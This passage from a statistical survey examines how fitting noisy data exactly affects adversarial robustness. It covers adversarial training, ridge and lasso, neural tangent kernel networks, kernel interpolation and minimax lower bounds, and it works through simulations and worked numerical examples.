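A single observation with ‖x‖₂ = 1 and y = 1 shows why. The best coefficient vector is a multiple cx, and for c between 0 and 1 the objective is (1 − c + δ_train c)². If δ_train < 1, the objective decreases in c until the exact fit at c = 1. If δ_train > 1, it increases in c, so the best choice is c = 0. Ridge regression instead gives c = 1/(1 + ν), which changes smoothly with ν. In simulations with 60 observations and 200 features, adversarial training also switched abruptly to exact interpolation at the predicted radius.

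In the running example, the threshold is about 0.025. An attack of that radius on new inputs raises the interpolator's risk from 0.0016 to about 0.08, while the true coefficients would have a risk of 0.0006 under the same attack. Training against this attack still returns the interpolator.

Training with a radius above the threshold helps, but not necessarily by much. With a training radius of 0.1, the squared length in the example falls only from 101 to about 40, and the adversarial risk at that radius stays above 0.4, compared with 0.047 for the best ridge penalty. The training objective measures errors against the recorded responses, so fitting the noise reduces the measured errors, but it has no such benefit on new inputs. At the interpolator, the attack adds 0.1² × 101 ≈ 1 per observation to the objective, but leaving the noise unfitted would also add σ² = 1. A larger training radius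 would counteract the fitting of noise, and Ribeiro and colleagues find in experiments that the best training radius is not always the radius of the test attack.

The model stores no noise when every training step uses a fresh observation. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) studies this case for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the coefficients after each observation. Up to constants, the risk evolves as in ordinary least squares with a learning rate and a ridge penalty that adapt during training. If the process converges, its limit solves a ridge problem. For the running example with a small learning rate and a training radius of 0.1, that limit would shrink the informative coefficients by about 8% and leave the weak ones at zero. Adversarial training on the fixed data set is therefore weak because it reuses observations whose noise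 the model can memorise.

Javanmard and colleagues find that the effect of adversarial training on standard risk also depends on the amount of data. With features of equal variance, it lowers the standard risk of overparameterized models, where some shrinkage is useful. With plenty of data, it raises standard risk.

### Ridge, lasso and ℓ∞ attacks

A ridge penalty limits the ℓ2 norm, whereas damage from ℓ∞ attacks depends on the ℓ1 norm. Ribeiro and Schön compare several methods on the data with twenty hidden factors, using 100 observations and inputs whose typical Euclidean length stays constant as p grows. With ridge regression, the ℓ1 norm grows with p at every penalty they try. For large p it grows as √p, like the interpolator's, and a larger penalty reduces only the constant factor.

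The lasso, which penalises the ℓ1 norm directly, and adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks both keep adversarial risk from increasing indefinitely. Adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks behaves like ridge regression up to a certain attack radius and sets all coefficients to zero beyond it.

Much of the protection comes from giving up on prediction. For a fixed penalty, the lasso's coefficients go to zero as p grows. Ribeiro and colleagues supply a formula that explains the same behaviour in ℓ∞ training: all coefficients are zero once the training radius reaches

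maxⱼ |(Xᵀy)ⱼ| / Σᵢ |yᵢ|.

When inputs have constant Euclidean length, individual features shrink as p grows, so this value falls roughly as 1/√p and eventually drops below any fixed radius. No method could avoid the conflict for these data, because even the best linear predictor has an ℓ1 norm that grows as √p.

When the signal is sparse, penalising the ℓ1 norm need not sacrifice so much accuracy. ℓ∞ training is then easier to tune than the lasso, whose penalty should be proportional to the usually unknown noise level σ. Ribeiro and colleagues prove an error bound for ℓ∞ training with a radius proportional to √(log p / n), whatever the value of σ. For large n this radius lies above the interpolation threshold, so the method no longer fits the noise exactly.

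They also predicted a trait of wheat plants from genetic data. With 1,000 features, the lasso and ℓ∞ training, both with tuned penalties, had clearly lower test errors on unaltered inputs than the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator. As they added features, the three methods became about equally accurate.

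## Two-layer networks near initialisation and nonparametric regression

Every model so far predicts with a weighted sum of its input features. Theorists have gone beyond this case by treating a very wide neural network as a linear model with an enormous number of features. They have also studied, without assuming a particular model, how much adversarial risk any method must incur if it fits noisy data closely.

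### Networks that are linear in their parameters

A two-layer network has one hidden layer of m neurons and predicts

f(w, x) = (1/√(mp)) Σⱼ uⱼ max(0, vⱼᵀx),

where w collects all m(p + 1) parameters, namely the input weights vⱼ and the output weights uⱼ. Training starts from a random w₀. If m is very large, tiny changes in all the parameters add up to a large change in the prediction, so the network can fit the data while w hardly moves. Close to w₀, the prediction is approximately

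f(w₀, x) + g(x)ᵀ(w − w₀),

where g(x) is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the parameters at w₀. This is the neural tangent kernel approximation. It is still nonlinear in x, but it is linear in w, so training amounts to linear regression with g(x) as the feature vector. Gradient descent then converges to the exact fit nearest to its starting point:

ŵ − w₀ = Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹(y − f₀).

The rows of G are the vectors g(xᵢ), and f₀ is the vector of the untrained network's predictions on the training inputs. The formula is that of the minimum-norm interpolator, with the kernel matrix K = GGᵀ in place of XXᵀ.

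The link between norm and robustness is weaker in the network than in a linear model, where gradient descent minimises the norm of the weight vector, which also determines how much an ℓ2 attack can change the prediction. In the network, gradient descent minimises the norm of the parameter change w − w₀, but the effect of an attack depends on the slope of f in x. This slope varies from input to input, and the smallest parameter change need not produce the smallest slopes.

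### From the kernel matrix back to a linear one

Hao and Zhang extend their divergence theorem for linear regression to this approximation. They assume that the true function is itself a tangent approximation, with parameters w* at most a fixed distance R from w₀, and that the noise variance σ² is fixed. With high probability, the trained network's standard risk is then at most a constant times

R²√(tr Σ/p)/n^(1/4) + σ²(n^(−1/8) + k*/n + n Σ_{i>k*} λᵢ²/(tr Σ)²),

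and its adversarial risk under ℓ2 attacks is at least a constant times

δ²σ²nT/(tr Σ)².

The theorem needs several conditions on the dimensions and the spectrum, with λ₁ fixed:

- k*/n → 0 and n Σ_{i>k*} λᵢ²/(tr Σ)² → 0, much as in linear regression.
- (tr Σ)²/(nT) → 0, which simply makes the lower bound diverge.
- The total variance tr Σ grows faster than n^(3/4).
- The number of features p grows faster than both n and tr Σ, and the number of neurons m grows faster than p².

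Since T is at most tr Σ, the second condition also requires tr Σ to grow more slowly than n, which leaves it a narrow range between n^(3/4) and n. The paper's example has one direction of variance 1 and about n² directions with variances of order n^(−6/5), so tr Σ is of order n^(4/5). The adversarial risk then grows at least as n^(1/5), and this lower bound increases by a factor of only 2.5 for every hundredfold increase in data.

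The main step of the proof replaces K by a matrix that is linear in XXᵀ. For two inputs whose angle has cosine c, the kernel of an infinitely wide network is

(‖x‖‖x′‖/p) · [c arccos(−c)/π + √(1 − c²)/(2π)].

Under the conditions above, all the inputs have squared length close to tr Σ, and different inputs are nearly perpendicular. For different inputs, c is therefore close to zero and the kernel is about xᵀx′/(2p) + tr Σ/(2πp). For an input paired with itself, c = 1 and the kernel is about tr Σ/p, which is larger than the same linear formula would give. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix corrects the diagonal:

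K ≈ (1/2p) · [XXᵀ + (tr Σ/π)11ᵀ + (1 − 1/π)(tr Σ)I],

where 11ᵀ is the matrix of ones. The matrix of ones affects only a single direction. The identity term acts like a ridge penalty of about 0.68 tr Σ, although the network has no explicit penalty and fits every response exactly. The curvature of the neurons plays the part that weak features played in the linear model, because it lets the network adjust its prediction at one training input without much effect at the others.

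Hao and Zhang then average the slope that training adds over new inputs. Substituting the approximate K into their expression gives

Xᵀ(XXᵀ + (tr Σ/π)11ᵀ + 0.68(tr Σ)I)⁻¹(y − f₀),

which is essentially the coefficient vector of a ridge regression. Noise contributes at least order σ²nT/(tr Σ)² to its squared length, and this is the theorem's lower bound. If nearly all the variance lies in a flat tail, the contribution is about 0.35σ²n/T, roughly a third of what the linear interpolator would have. The bound is much weaker when a few strong directions dominate tr Σ, because they also raise the implicit penalty.

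Two features of the theorem limit how far it applies to networks. First, the proof sets the adversarial risk equal to δ² times the mean squared slope, as if the network were linear in x throughout the attack radius. This is reasonable for a very small attack, but the theorem is stated for any fixed radius.

Second, the network has little to learn because the true function is already close to the untrained network. The squared length of g(x) averages tr Σ/p, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the mean squared difference between the two is at most R²·tr Σ/p. This bound goes to zero under the theorem's conditions. In the paper's example it falls as n^(−6/5), while the theorem guarantees only n^(−1/8) for the trained network. The result does show that fitting noise can turn a network with bounded slopes into one with unbounded slopes. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of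 NTK Neural Networks*, object that the theorem's assumptions on the true function effectively reduce the network to a linear model.

### Kernel fits in a fixed number of dimensions

Hou and colleagues keep the number of input features d fixed while n grows. The inputs lie in the unit cube with a density bounded above and away from zero, the noise is Gaussian, and the true function is bounded and has some smoothness. Their networks have at least two hidden layers and output exactly zero at initialisation. In the infinite-width limit, the norm that gradient descent minimises is equivalent to a Sobolev norm of order (d + 1)/2, which measures the size of a function and its derivatives up to that order. Training to convergence therefore finds, up to this equivalence, the smoothest function that passes through all the noisy responses.

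That function is still not robust. If nδᵈ → ∞, its adversarial risk under ℓ2 attacks of radius δ is at least a constant times log(nδᵈ). A ball of radius δ around a typical input contains about nδᵈ training inputs, and the fitted function equals the noisy response at each one. The spread between the largest and smallest of N Gaussian noise terms grows as σ√(log N), so the function varies by at least about that much within the ball. Squaring this variation gives the logarithmic bound. The condition nδᵈ → ∞ allows δ to shrink as n grows, provided it shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/d), the typical spacing between training inputs.

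This growth is much slower than in linear regression, where an attack of fixed relative size adds an error proportional to n. A linear model has the same slope at every input, so an attack combines the effects of all n noise terms. In fixed dimension, the adversary moves the input to a nearby training point with an unusually large noise term, and distant noise terms have little effect.

Hou and colleagues prove that the bound holds once the training time exceeds n^(1+6/d), even if the network does not yet fit the data exactly. As in linear regression, the smallest eigenvalue determines how long the slowest part of the fit takes. Here that eigenvalue is of the same order as the distance between the two closest training inputs, which is typically about n^(−2/d). Most data sets should therefore need only somewhat longer than n^(1+2/d). The larger exponent in the theorem covers rare data sets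 in which two inputs nearly coincide.

Stopping early avoids the problem. For true functions with smoothness s > d/2, a stopping time of n^((d+1)/(2s+d)) gives an adversarial risk of order

n^(−2s/(2s+d)) + δ^(2 min(1,s)),

and no method can achieve a better rate over all such functions. With 1,000 observations, d = 5 and s = 3, this stopping time is about 43, ignoring constants, while the divergence theorem starts at about four million. The theorems don't say where between these times robustness is lost. In the paper's experiments with the exact kernel, on one-dimensional data, five-dimensional data and a medical data set, the adversarial risk first fell and then rose with training time. It rose steeply in one dimension but levelled off in the other two cases.

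In fixed dimension, the minimum-norm fit with the ordinary kernel can also be inaccurate on unaltered inputs, which might make its failure under attack unsurprising. Hou and colleagues therefore study a kernel adapted from work by Haas and colleagues, which adds a narrow spike of width n^(−3/d) to the network's kernel. The resulting fit is consistent for smooth true functions, because each spike fits the noise in one training label and affects a negligible share of new inputs. The same logarithmic lower bound applies to this fit.

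### The price of fitting closely by any method

The proof for the minimum-norm network uses only the fact that the function passes through the noisy responses. Peng and Yang turn this observation into a theory of all methods that fit the data closely. They measure closeness by a tolerance η, the largest gap allowed between a fitted value and its response, so an exact fit has η = 0. The inputs again fill a cube of fixed dimension d, and the true function has Hölder smoothness β, which for β = 1 means a bounded slope.

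Without any requirement to fit closely, the best achievable worst-case adversarial risk is of order

δ^(2 min(1,β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

Requiring the fit to come within η of every training label adds the average, over new inputs, of the largest (|εᵢ| − η)² among training inputs within reach of the attack, counting only noise terms with |εᵢ| > η. For the lower bound, it is enough to consider a true function that is zero everywhere. The labels are then only noise, so the fit must come within η of the noise at every training input, and the adversary can move a new input to the training input within reach that has the largest |εᵢ|.

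To show that this extra term is also sufficient, Peng and Yang take an estimator that is already optimal under attack and change its values only at the training inputs. New inputs almost never coincide with these points, so the standard risk stays the same. But the adversary can move an input onto one of them. With Gaussian noise, the extra term behaves as follows.

| Tolerance η | Training inputs in reach, nδᵈ | Extra adversarial risk |
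|---|---|---|
| at least a certain multiple of √(log n) | any number | no larger than the standard rate |
| at most a fixed multiple of σ | tending to zero | of order nδᵈ |
| at most a fixed multiple of σ | of order 1 or more | at least a constant |
| at most a fixed multiple of σ | more than a multiple of log n | of order log(nδᵈ) |

For tolerances in between, the risk cannot fall at any polynomial rate once δ exceeds the spacing n^(−1/d).

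For example, with 1,000 observations, one input feature and β = 1, the standard rate is about 0.01, ignoring constants. An unrestricted method can keep this rate against attacks of radius up to about 0.1. A close fit loses it at a radius of about 0.00001, a hundredth of the average spacing between training inputs. At a fixed radius, more data increase the adversarial risk of a close fit, because more noise terms come within reach. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. More features reduce the problem by spreading out the training inputs. Going from one feature to five increases the spacing between 1,000 inputs from about 0.001 to 0.25.

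### Simulations with a single input

Peng and Yang test the theory with inputs drawn uniformly from [−2, 2] and Gaussian noise of variance 0.5. They use three smooth true functions and training sets of 80, 150 and 300 observations. For each fitted function they search a dense grid for the worst input within the attack radius, then average the squared error over 100 test inputs. They report medians over 100 repetitions. The table shows their results for the true function x³ − x and 80 observations.

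| Method | No attack | Radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, not interpolating | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, moved to within 0.91 of each response | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| The same, moved to within 0.3 of each response | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a singular kernel, exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour, exact fit | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer network with the smallest weights, exact fit | 0.823 | 2.639 |

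The first three methods differ only at the training inputs, so their risks under attack differ only because some fit the responses more closely. The singular kernel gives infinite weight to a training input at its own location, so it fits the responses exactly, yet it keeps the optimal rate on unaltered inputs. Without an attack, it is almost as accurate as the ordinary local polynomial, but at radius 0.05 its risk is five times that of the local polynomial.

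For the true function x + cos(3x) and a perturbation radius of 0.1, the singular-kernel interpolator's adversarial risk rose from 1.233 with 80 observations to 2.246 with 300, while the ordinary local polynomial's fell from 0.191 to 0.121. A rough calculation reproduces the interpolator's figures. An interval of radius 0.1 contains about 4 of the 80 training inputs, or 15 of the 300. When the noise has variance 0.5, the largest of 4 squared noise terms averages about 1.2, and the largest of 15 about 2.2.

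### Networks that learn their features

The tangent approximation fixes the features g(x) before training begins. Networks used in practice generally change their features as they learn, so neither kernel theorem applies to them. Hou and colleagues list feature learning, finite width and a growing number of dimensions as open problems.

Peng and Yang's lower bound holds however a method arrives at its fit, so it covers networks that learn features. They conclude that overparameterized deep networks are fundamentally incapable of robustness, but the bound supports this only when the training error is very small and the training inputs are dense compared with the attack radius. Their result for deep networks assumes a mean squared training error of at most a constant times σ²/n, which for 10,000 observations is on the order of 0.0001σ². With a million observations spread over a cube with d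 = 100 dimensions and an attack radius of δ = 0.1, nδᵈ is 10⁻⁹⁴, so the extra adversarial risk in the bound is negligible and the bound does not exclude a robust exact fit. Bubeck and Sellke's sum of smooth bumps shows that such fits can exist when the inputs are far apart. None of these theorems establishes whether a network that learns its features would find one.

The experiments provide only suggestive evidence. In the simulation, the smallest-weights network, whose hidden weights are unrestricted, did worst under attack, but its results varied widely and it was also the least accurate method without an attack. Peng and Yang also trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel economy of 300 cars from their weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the median squared error on other cars rose from 0.595 to 0.681.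 Under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1, on inputs scaled to between 0 and 1, it rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The increase under attack was smaller when the network used all the available predictors. These results fit the theory, but the experiment does not separate the effect of memorising noise from the effects of other changes in the network during those 970 epochs.
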